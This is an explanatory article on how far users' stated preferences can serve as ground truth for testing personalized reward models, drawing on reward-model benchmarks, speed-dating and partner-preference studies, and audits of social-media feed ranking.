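# How Well Self-Reported Preferences Validate Personalized Reward Models

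## What a personalized reward model is and what it can be checked against

A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and each score is meant to reflect how much people would prefer that answer. Chatbot developers use these scores to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers, or to pick the best of several drafts. A personalized reward model's score depends on the user as well as the question and the answer, so it can rank the same two replies in opposite orders for an engineer and a teenager.

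Testing a personalized reward model requires deciding which reply is right for a given user. Many testers rely on what the user says in a survey response, profile or written request, and use those statements as the ground truth, the labels a benchmark treats as correct. But people do not always choose what they say they want, and what they choose does not always benefit them. The value of a high score against self-reports depends on how large these two gaps are.

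### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Reward models are trained on a large number of comparisons. In each, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Some interfaces also record how much better it is, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback that almost everyone reduces the judgment to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

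A statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 turns these comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over all pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Only differences between scores affect the probability, so a score of 3.1 means nothing by itself.

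A reward score shared by all users works poorly when they disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared score averages the two preferences, rates the answers about equally and satisfies neither user. If 70 percent of users prefer the formal answer, its score settles about 0.85 above the casual answer's, because the sigmoid of 0.85 is about 0.7, and the model then rates the formal answer higher for everybody.

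The remedy is to let the score depend on the user. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer, with r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The Bradley-Terry formula is otherwise unchanged, with r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u) inside the sigmoid.

The contents of u vary. It can be survey answers, such as age, country or how heavily the person weights factual accuracy against creativity. It can also be a profile written by the user or inferred by a language model. Past choices can be included in the prompt as examples; one method in the comparison by Dong and colleagues retrieves the three earlier choices most similar to the current question. The training procedure can also learn a user vector, a list of numbers fitted to each person's past choices that makes the score favor some features of an answer over others. With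 enough data per person, a developer can train a separate reward model for each user.

Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the answer labeled as preferred higher than the other. Random guessing gives 50 percent. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the model learns to classify pairs while the developer wants a better chatbot. The labels are a further proxy if they do not record what the tester cares about.

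### Statement, choice and benefit

A student might write in her profile that she wants hints, not solutions, but take the full solution most evenings when a chatbot offers her both. Her profile is a stated preference, and her evening choices are a revealed preference. User benefit is how much better off she is afterwards, regardless of what she said or chose, and here it depends on whether she learns the material. A model could predict any one of the three and get the other two wrong. Her statement may well be a better guide to benefit than her choices, so it would be a mistake to treat choices as the standard for judging statements.

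Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a finer distinction among six things an AI system might follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, the person's interest or well-being, and values. The first two are forms of what the user says. Informed preferences are what someone would want if rational and well informed, and they fall somewhere between what the user chooses and what benefits them. Values include obligations to other people, which no test of personal fit covers.

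Gabriel makes an empirical and a moral argument against relying on choices alone. Observed behavior fits many reward functions, so inferring a preference from it requires assumptions about how rational the person is. The moral argument is that people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply, and people with few opportunities may learn to want little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment and that models trained on them may fail to benefit the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) leaves the choice of target more open. "Do as I say, not as I do" might be the best policy for a user who thinks the AI could act better than he does. Another option is "do as I ought to", but neither statements nor behavior can establish what the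 user ought to do.

A benchmark can also measure something other than its stated target. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) aims to help developers provide "maximal benefits" for individual users. Its ground truth comes from simulated users, each a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models, so the labels don't record what any person said, chose or gained. Zollo and colleagues say the simulated users are not a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior and offer the benchmark as a testing ground for algorithms, which is a fair use of it.

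A score against statements validates a model as a predictor of choices if models that score high against statements also score high against choices, or at least if models rank in the same order on both. The benchmark result alone doesn't establish either condition, because both depend on how often the statement-based labels match the choices and on where they differ.

### How much accuracy carries over

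Let p be the model's accuracy on labels derived from statements, and let a be the rate at which those labels match the user's actual choices. With two answers per pair, the model predicts the choice correctly in two situations: it agrees with a label that is right about the choice, or it disagrees with a label that is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

accuracy on choices = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

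With p = 0.9 and a = 0.6, this gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. A model with a benchmark score of 0.9 would therefore predict the user's choices eight percentage points above chance. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 improves those predictions by two points, and even a perfect benchmark score would yield 0.60. If a were below 0.5, a higher benchmark score would mean worse predictions.

The same rule applies when going from what the user chooses to what benefits them. Suppose we could tell which answer in each pair would leave the user better off, and the user picked that answer 70 percent of the time. If the errors are again independent, the 0.58 falls to about 0.53.

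Real errors are rarely independent, and this matters more than the formula suggests. Take a user who says he wants short answers, and 100 pairs that each offer a short and a long one. On 60 factual questions he does pick the short answer. On 40 health questions he picks the long one, so labels derived from his statement are right 60 times. Three models each match those labels on 90 pairs:

- One departs from the labels on 6 factual and 4 health questions. It predicts 58 choices correctly, as the formula says.
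- Another departs on 10 factual questions. It inherits every mistake in the labels and adds its own, for 50 correct.
- A third departs on 10 health questions, perhaps because it has learned from other people that health answers need detail. Its benchmark "errors" are all correct predictions, and it gets 70.

All three score 90 percent on the benchmark. In general, accuracy on choices can lie anywhere between |p + a − 1| and 1 − |p − a|. Rankings can also flip. A model that departed from the labels on 20 health questions would score 80 percent on both measures, which would put it behind the other three on the benchmark but ahead of them on choices.

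An experiment with money at stake gives a measured value for a. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, predicted 71 percent of the new choices from the written instructions, 74 percent from the earlier choices, and 65 percent with no information about the person. With a = 0.71, the formula implies that a model with 90 percent accuracy on statement-based labels would predict about 67 percent of choices, only about two percentage points more than Claude predicted with no information.

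Independence fails in this experiment too, but favorably, since the statement-based and choice-based predictions agreed more often when the statement-based one was right. They agreed in 75 percent of cases overall. If agreement had been unrelated to whether the statement-based prediction was right, the choice-based predictions would have been correct about 60 percent of the time, but they were correct 74 percent of the time. This is partly because some lotteries were easy, and both predictors got nearly all of those right. A model trained on statement-based labels is not guaranteed to show the same pattern, because training pushes it to copy the labels' mistakes too.

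The rate a also combines different failures. A person may hold a clear preference and word it badly, or the label-maker may misread a good description. Ellis and Huang found evidence of bad wording, since accuracy rose to 73 percent when Claude itself wrote the instructions from the person's first 13 choices. Lotteries are a narrow domain, however, so 0.71 may not hold for chatbot answers.

### The pooled baseline and personal gain

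Even when the labels are sound, a personalized reward model can score well without using anything specific to the user. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of answers. On 800 of them, every user prefers the same answer because the other one is muddled or wrong, and on the other 200, users split evenly. A pooled baseline, which is a model trained on everyone's data but given no information about the individual user, can get the 800 right and half of the 200, for an accuracy of 90 percent. A personalized model that scores 91 percent is far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but its personal gain, the accuracy that information about the individual adds to the pooled baseline, is one percentage point. If it also gets the 800 right, it is right on 110 of the 200 pairs where users differ.

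Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In a set of Reddit summaries that Dong and colleagues examined, the majority verdict of five annotators matched each individual annotator on 81 to 87 percent of pairs, and most of the personalization methods performed about equally well. Personalization helped most on a synthetic dataset built from opposed preferences, where the majority verdict matched individuals only 51 to 59 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of users' own choices. That consistency sets a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach. On *Personalized RewardBench*, by Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), whose labels come from users' stated needs, a general model that never received the user's profile scored highest, at 75.94 percent.

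Pooled baselines are hard to beat. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a filtered part of PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, a pooled Bradley-Terry model reached 64.3 percent accuracy, while three personalized methods scored between 54 and 58 percent. Adding inferred personas to the pooled model gave 63.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

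A personalized model that scores below the baseline may still have learned something about its users. In the 1,000-pair example, a model could get 160 of the 200 contested pairs right but only 690 of the 800 easy ones. Its weak general judgment would then bring its score down to 85 percent, five points below the baseline. A model can also beat the baseline for reasons other than personalization. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.3 percent on PRISM for a personalized model that writes out its reasoning, against 63.3 percent for a pooled one. The two models differ in design as well as in the user information they draw on, so the two-point gain can't be attributed to personalization alone.

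A cleaner measurement keeps the model fixed and changes only the user information. Zhang and colleagues did this in a preliminary test with an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a person to compare answers. The judge was OpenAI's o3, on a 15 percent sample of PRISM:

| User information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| Self-description | 63.22% |
| Demographic details | 63.34% |
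| User's own weights for qualities such as factuality | 63.63% |
| Persona inferred by the judge | 64.02% |
| User's written requirements for the AI's output | 64.24% |
| Persona, requirements and weights together | 66.17% |

Here the statements are the input and people's ratings are the ground truth, so the table indicates how much a statement helps predict a choice. A single kind of statement adds between 0.8 and 1.8 points. Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs but gave no error margins for these figures, so the smallest differences may be noise.

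Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, isolated the personal part of a reward model. Their model gives each user a vector made of a shared component plus a personal deviation, so setting every deviation to zero leaves a pooled model that is otherwise identical. They tested this on 200 users from Community Alignment, a multi-country preference dataset, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own vector predicted held-out choices no better than the vector of another user chosen at random.

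The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. On synthetic users with planted tastes, one shared vector scored 0.52 and personal vectors scored 0.91. Eldagla and colleagues traced a rival method's very high earlier result to a formatting bug in its released code. The code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could score about 0.98 by detecting the punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy fell to about 0.59.

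They do not conclude that individual preferences are absent from the real data, and the P-GenRM table supports the same caution. Their vectors were learned from choices alone, while Zhang and colleagues' judge had access to what users had written. A signal planted in PRISM could be recovered from 15 pairs per user, but a weaker or differently encoded one might not be.

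## Partner preferences: do people like the traits they ask for?

Research on romantic partners is the longest-running test of whether people like the attributes they say they want. In the late 1930s, the sociologists Reuben Hill and Harold Christensen listed 18 qualities, such as a dependable character and good financial prospects, and asked people how important each was in a spouse. *The Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preferences* (Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues, 2014) describes how sociologists reused the list for decades and largely assumed it was valid. One of them wrote in 1958 that nobody could tell how far "check-marks on paper" matched people's actual values, then assumed a fairly strong match. Psychologists began testing that assumption seriously only around 2000.

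The same problem arises with chatbots. A dater who asks for ambition and a user who asks for brevity both rate an attribute in the abstract. Later they react to a particular person or answer that has many other attributes.

### Four-minute dates

Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, ran speed-dating events for 163 undergraduates at Northwestern University. One to two weeks beforehand, each student rated how important it was that an ideal partner be physically attractive, have good earning prospects and be personable. They also rated how much each trait would matter in deciding whether to see someone again after a four-minute date. Each student then went on 9 to 13 such dates. After each one, they had two minutes to rate the person on the same traits and record their romantic desire and sense of chemistry. After the event, they marked "yes" or "no"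 online for each person they had met.

The advance ratings are the stated preferences. To measure revealed preferences, Eastwick and Finkel fitted a separate line for each student, relating, for example, the student's desire for each date to how attractive the student found that date. A steep slope means that attractiveness mattered a lot to that student. If stated preferences predict liking, students who rated attractiveness as very important should have steeper slopes for it.

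People's stated preferences did not predict which traits they liked in partners. Eastwick and Finkel computed 72 correlations between how much people said they wanted a trait and how strongly that trait predicted their responses to partners. These covered three traits, three outcomes, four versions of the question and two ways of scoring the answers. Two correlations were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results.

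Careless answers to the questionnaire don't explain this, since students' ratings of attractiveness in an ideal partner correlated at 0.68 with their ratings a month later. The reliability of the slopes is less certain. The slopes for desire and chemistry correlated at 0.62, but both came from the same dozen dates, so we don't know how similar a student's slopes would have been at a second event.

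Men and women also differed in the traits they said they wanted, but these traits had similar correlations with romantic interest for both sexes. On average, men rated the importance of attractiveness at 8.0 out of 9 and women rated it at 7.2, while women rated earning prospects at 7.7 and men rated them at 6.9. Yet a speed-dating partner's perceived attractiveness correlated with romantic interest at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women. The correlations for earning prospects were 0.19 for men and 0.16 for women.

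The 2014 meta-analysis by Eastwick and colleagues confirmed this on a much larger scale. It combined 97 sets of results from studies in which people evaluated someone they had met, whether a new acquaintance or a spouse. Attractiveness correlated with romantic evaluations at about 0.40 and earning prospects at about 0.10, with no significant difference between men and women in either. Selective publication is an unlikely explanation, because most of the articles had never reported these correlations by sex, and the team had to get many of them from the original researchers. But the meta-analysis compares men with women, and a person's sex is only a rough guide to what that person said they wanted.

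### Judging a profile and judging a person

Sex differences in stated preferences do show up when people judge photographs or written profiles. In an online dating study of 6,483 people, a profile's attractiveness predicted men's first messages about 1.3 times as strongly as women's, while income predicted women's messages about 1.9 times as strongly as men's. But Eastwick says in UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) that the difference in the weight given to attractiveness "completely evaporates" after people interact face to face.

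Eastwick and Finkel offer two reasons why stated preferences might not predict attraction in person. People may not know what drives their reactions, and so report a theory about what ought to attract them. They also fill in questionnaires while calm, when they may misjudge what will affect them once they are attracted to someone.

A simpler reason may be that some attributes are easier to name than others. *Relational Consensus and Gendered Differentiation*, a study of the ranked ideals of Chinese university students, cautions that this may affect its own data. Shared values and responsibility are familiar ways to describe a good partner, while physical attraction may depend on a particular person's voice, manner and conversation. A profile mostly lists things that are easy to name, so it resembles the questionnaire more than a date does.

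A chatbot user's stated preference might likewise predict what she thinks of a description, such as "a short answer with sources", better than what she thinks of the answer itself. A test of stated preferences should therefore have people judge full answers.

### How to measure a match

Speed-dating analyses usually take one trait at a time. A matching measure combines all of them into a single number for each person, in three steps:

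1. The person rates how desirable each trait is in an ideal partner, then rates an actual partner on the same traits.
2. The researcher correlates the two lists across traits. The result is near 1 if the partner is high on the traits the person wants most and low on those the person wants least.
3. The researcher checks whether people with a higher match also feel more positively about their partners.

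This raw match is seriously flawed because it can be high even if the person's own tastes play no part. Nearly everyone wants a loyal partner and hardly anyone wants a careless one, and most people also rate their partners as more loyal than careless, so the two lists will correlate regardless. People who think well of their partners also tend to credit them with good traits, so the raw match can predict liking even if it doesn't reflect individual tastes.

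The correction is to subtract the sample average from every rating before step 2. The ideal ratings then measure how this person's wishes differ from other people's, and the partner ratings measure how this partner differs from other partners.

Suppose Mia rates her ideal partner and then her boyfriend Tom from 1 to 11 on three traits. The average ideals below are close to real survey averages, and the other numbers are invented.

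| | Loyal | Attractive | Disorganized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's ideal | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Average ideal | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Mia's rating of Tom | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Average rating of a partner | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Mia's ideal minus average | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Tom minus average | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The corrected correlation between Mia's ideal and Tom is zero, although the raw match of 0.95 suggests that she got what she asked for. To get the corrected figure, we multiply the last two rows trait by trait and add the results: (1 × 1) + (−2 × 0) + (1 × −1) = 0. Mia is unusual in caring little about looks and in tolerating some mess, but Tom is average-looking and tidier than most. The average person's ideal matches Tom at 0.99, slightly better than Mia's does.

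The correction removes the part of Mia's statement that we could have guessed without asking her. It doesn't show that her statement was false, since she does want loyalty and Tom is loyal.

### Ten thousand people and 35 traits

Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, applied these measures to 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated 35 traits in an ideal partner. Those in a relationship rated their partner on the same traits, and single people rated the person they would most like to be with. Participants also answered six questions about how they felt about that person, including whether they were romantically interested and whether they would turn to them first with a problem.

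The raw match predicted these feelings with a standardized effect of 0.37, meaning that people one standard deviation higher on the match were 0.37 standard deviations more positive. The effect was also 0.37 when the team replaced each person's own ideals with the sample's average ideals, so using a person's own ideals did not improve the raw measure's predictions.

The corrected match had an effect of 0.19. When one model included both matches, the effect was 0.34 for the match to the average ideal and 0.11 for the corrected match. A person's own stated ideals therefore carry some information, but about a third as much as the average ideal. These figures may be too high, because the same person supplied the ideals, the partner ratings and the feelings. Eastwick and colleagues expect smaller effects if the partners describe themselves.

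Stated preferences for single traits predicted liking less well. On average, a one-standard-deviation increase in a trait went with a 0.27 increase in romantic evaluation. For people whose stated desire for that trait was one standard deviation above average, the increase was about 0.31. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes around 4,475 participants, so the speed-dating study, with 163 students, could easily have missed it. Its near-zero correlations are good evidence against a strong link between stated preferences and liking, but they provide little evidence against a weak one.

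Stated preferences were most informative about traits on which people disagree. People's ideals for religiousness varied widely, and the effect for that trait was 0.13, more than three times the average. The effect for loyalty, which almost everybody wants, was 0.03.

The sample as a whole also made some consistent mistakes. Participants ranked "a good listener" 5th of the 35 traits in importance, but it ranked 14th in how well it predicted romantic feelings. "Smells good" rose from 15th to 4th, and "a good lover" from 12th to 1st. A pooled baseline could learn to correct errors like these from other people's choices.

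### The case that preferences do guide choice

Several groups of researchers dispute the idea that people don't know what they want. In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*, Li, Yong and colleagues argue that earlier speed-dating studies looked at the wrong range of partners. Li says in ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* that men and women differ mostly in what they want to avoid, and that events for students and professionals may include few people who are very low in status or attractiveness. Li reports that people's choices when they first met potential partners did reflect what they said they valued.

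The objection is a good one, and it applies beyond speed dating. If "I want an ambitious partner" means "I won't date someone with no ambition at all", the preference will have no visible effect among people who all have some ambition. Spouses and most-desired acquaintances usually meet that minimum already. A chatbot test will miss the same kind of preference if both answers in every pair meet the user's minimum requirements.

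Gerlach, Arslan and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Validity and Adjustment of Ideal Partner Preferences*, used a different measure. They recorded people's ideals before a relationship began and tested whether those ideals predicted the traits of their eventual partners. Correlations between ideals and partners' traits can look impressive. In the 43-country data, where people reported both at the same time, the correlations averaged 0.33 across the 35 traits and reached 0.57 for religiousness.

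Eastwick, Finkel and Simpson (2019) object that such a correlation includes no measure of choosing or liking. Educated people mostly meet other educated people. They may come to value education because it is common around them, and end up with educated partners without ever favoring the more educated of two people they meet. People who value a trait also tend to see more of it in others; the correlation was about 0.16 in ratings of speed-dating partners. Recording the ideals in advance, as Gerlach and colleagues did, rules out the possibility that people adjusted their ideals to fit the partner, but not these other explanations. On the other hand, someone who wants a funny partner might join a comedy group to find one. The stated preference would then be guiding behavior, but a test of reactions to people already met would not detect it.

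A third measure is the distance between an ideal and a partner, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps on each trait. *Contrasting Computational Models of Mate Preference Integration Across 45 Countries* compares simulated mating markets with data from 14,487 people. In the best-fitting model, people combine their preferences through this kind of distance. People whom others find more desirable also fulfill their own preferences better. But distance has the same flaw as the raw match when used to test individual taste. Tom is 1.7 points from Mia's ideal but only 1.0 from the average ideal.

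Some of the best evidence for the reply comes from Eastwick and colleagues themselves. In a separate American sample, 189 people stated their ideals while single and had a new partner about three and a half months later. Their corrected match predicted their feelings about that partner with an effect of 0.24. Among 687 people who stayed single, the effect on feelings about the person they most desired was 0.01. The team has no firm explanation for the difference. People's distinctive wishes probably do influence whom they like, but the influence is small and depends on the circumstances.

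### Comparing a statement with the average statement

A test of how well a person's statement predicts what they like should compare its predictions with those made from the average person's statement. Suppose a chatbot user writes that she wants clear, accurate answers without padding, and a model given this text correctly predicts 70 of her next 100 choices. If the model correctly predicts 68 when given a summary of what users in general ask for instead, her own statement has added only two correct predictions, and the 70 is weak evidence for using it as ground truth.

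A similar check is to give the model a statement from another user, chosen at random. Eldagla and colleagues did the equivalent with learned user vectors. Both comparisons are most informative when the paired answers differ in something users disagree about, such as length or tone.

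## Social media feeds: ranking by clicks or by what users say they want

People's statements were weak predictors of whom they liked in the dating studies, but many researchers who study social media distrust users' choices instead. Much like a personalized reward model, a feed's ranking algorithm scores each post for a particular user, then puts the highest-scoring posts first. The score mostly predicts engagement, such as clicking, liking, replying to or lingering on a post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm combined predictions of ten such actions. Ranking this way treats what users do as evidence of what they want.

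Platforms rank by engagement because it keeps people on the site. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with participants from seven large platforms. In one experiment it cites, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020. Over the next three months, those users spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. This would be a strong argument for engagement ranking only if time spent were a good measure of benefit.

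### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter (now X) showed users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline while hiding them. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline reflects the user's choices about whom to follow, so any difference between the two timelines comes from the ranking.

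Each user then rated all the tweets in random order. There were about 18 different tweets per survey, since the two timelines shared 2.35 on average. Users reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also reported which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about either side. Finally, they said whether they want to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter. Milli and colleagues scored "no" as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1.

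Tweets in the engagement ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about those opponents after seeing the engagement ranking, and they felt angrier but also slightly happier.

Users were about equally satisfied with the engagement-ranked and chronological timelines. In the preprint of the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report average scores of 0.526 for engagement-ranked tweets and 0.507 for chronological ones, a small but statistically significant advantage for the algorithm. For political tweets, the chronological timeline scored higher, at 0.519 compared with 0.465. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm does not cater to stated preferences. Their results better support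 the narrower conclusion that predicted engagement is weakly informative about what users say they want in general, and misleading for political tweets.

The audit compared people's statements about tweets with a ranking built mainly to predict clicks, but it did not record which tweets they clicked. Cunningham and colleagues note that such rankings often contain hundreds of other terms. So the mismatch on politics could come partly from those terms or from poor predictions, not only from people engaging with tweets they would rather not see.

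### Re-ranking by stated preference

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated highest, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement ranking, this timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was less partisan and hostile.

But the new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore give people a calmer feed by showing them less disagreement.

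This result depends heavily on how the researchers handled ties. An average score of about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 is possible only if users answered "yes" to at least half the tweets, or about nine out of 18. For many users, the new timeline was therefore mostly a random selection from the tweets they had approved. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties by hostility toward the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more content from their own side. The researchers' rule produced this improvement by choosing among tweets that users had rated equally.

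The small pool of tweets is another limitation. Half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for users to approve.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether ranking by stated preference favors the user's own group. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study by Agan and others that found the opposite of the Twitter result for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking favored the user's own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults' self-curated feeds contained about as much content from across the political divide as a feed that maximized engagement. This may be partly because 30 percent of the interviewees were political independents. The self-curated feeds also had less in common with the engagement-maximizing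 feed than randomly ordered feeds did, so stated preferences and engagement conflicted much more sharply than on Twitter.

### Some choices match stated values better than others

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, observed what users engaged with. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and societal security. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from accounts these people followed. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of their own values with the ranking of values in the posts.

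The average correlation was 0.30 for everything the followed accounts posted, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation was −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04.

Replies may explain this, because they were nearly uncorrelated with people's stated values (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Likes and reposts don't explain it, since both matched those values fairly well. The correlations were 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans for likes, and 0.41 and 0.28 for reposts. People often reply to posts to argue with them, and Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The algorithm may therefore be showing people more of what they argue against. This explanation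 is tentative, since the data contained only 961 labeled actions from 149 people, and replies are a small fraction of engagement.

So whether users' behavior conflicts with their statements may depend on which behavior the researcher counts. Following an account and reposting are also choices, and here they agreed with the statements. A chatbot developer who counted follow-up messages as approval could make the same mistake as a platform that counts replies, since users write back both when an answer interests them and when it fails.

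What users are asked about also matters. Epstein and colleagues asked about general values, much as the dating researchers asked about ideal traits, whereas Milli and colleagues asked about a tweet the user had just read. The Milli audit therefore provides little evidence that a description written in advance would pick out the same tweets.

### Articles people want to read and articles they would ideally read

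In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of preference in an experiment. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They then trained models on these ratings to predict a new reader's actual and ideal preferences among ten of the articles from the reader's responses to the other 42.

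In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each received one article recommendation, based on their predicted actual preferences, based on their predicted ideal preferences, or chosen at random. The two models often produced the same recommendation, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they differed. Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one from the set of ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whichever they chose, so the later ratings include those from people who would have skipped it.

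| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

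People were less likely to choose the articles that matched their ideals, but felt better off for having read them.

However, the experiment compares two self-reports, since both preferences came from survey questions and the "actual" model never learned from clicks. One self-report was a better guide to choices, and the other was a better guide to later reports of benefit. A benchmark built from self-reports could therefore favor different models depending on whether it asked people what they want or what they would ideally want.

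The benefit is also self-reported. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a celebrity paternity scandal. Nobody checked whether the people who read the finance tips managed their money better. The ideal recommendations had an advantage of 0.69 points before people read the article and 0.71 afterwards, so reading it hardly changed their assessment. They may have predicted the benefit accurately, or they may have thought that finance articles are good for people and scandal articles are not, and answered the questions accordingly. The payment figures don't resolve this, because nobody actually paid.

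Enjoyment is also a benefit, and users enjoyed the actual-preference recommendations more. Calling the ideal-preference recommendations better for users assumes that feeling better off matters more than enjoying the article. That may be a reasonable judgment, but it doesn't follow from the data.

In the training data, people's actual preference for the article the personalized model picked averaged 59.1 on a 100-point scale, against 52.5 for the single most popular article overall. For ideal preferences, the figures were 68.3 and 65.1. Personalization thus added about half as much for ideal preferences as for actual ones. This would make sense if people share much of what they call ideal, as in the dating studies.

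### How more engagement can mean less welfare

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain how users' choices can mislead even a platform that only wants to make them happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

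In their model, a user has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive self, which reacts only to the latest post. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it still wants to be there.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self wants to continue.
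- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next post without deciding to.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post has a net value of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until a post fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases gives

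session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.5, and the platform gradually makes its posts harder to resist without making them any more valuable:

| p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Sessions triple in length while the user's welfare falls to zero. Above p = 0.8, a visit would on average leave the user worse off. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the user stops visiting and engagement drops from six posts to zero. The platform's data would show steady success until the user quit "cold turkey".

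Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p is 0 and q is 0.8, sessions again last five posts, but welfare is 10 instead of 1. A platform can't tell these cases apart by session length, but it might be able to with a survey. If users say they wanted to see about two posts and they saw five, the three extra posts imply that p is 0.75. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. Users' statements are useful here as a check on behavior, and this takes far fewer of them than ranking every post would.

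The model shows that choices can mislead, but not how often they do. It assumes that the reflective self is right, but a survey may not capture what that self wants, because respondents may give the answer that sounds respectable. One choice in the model, whether to visit the platform, does track welfare. This suggests that a platform could learn more from whether people come back than from how long they stay.

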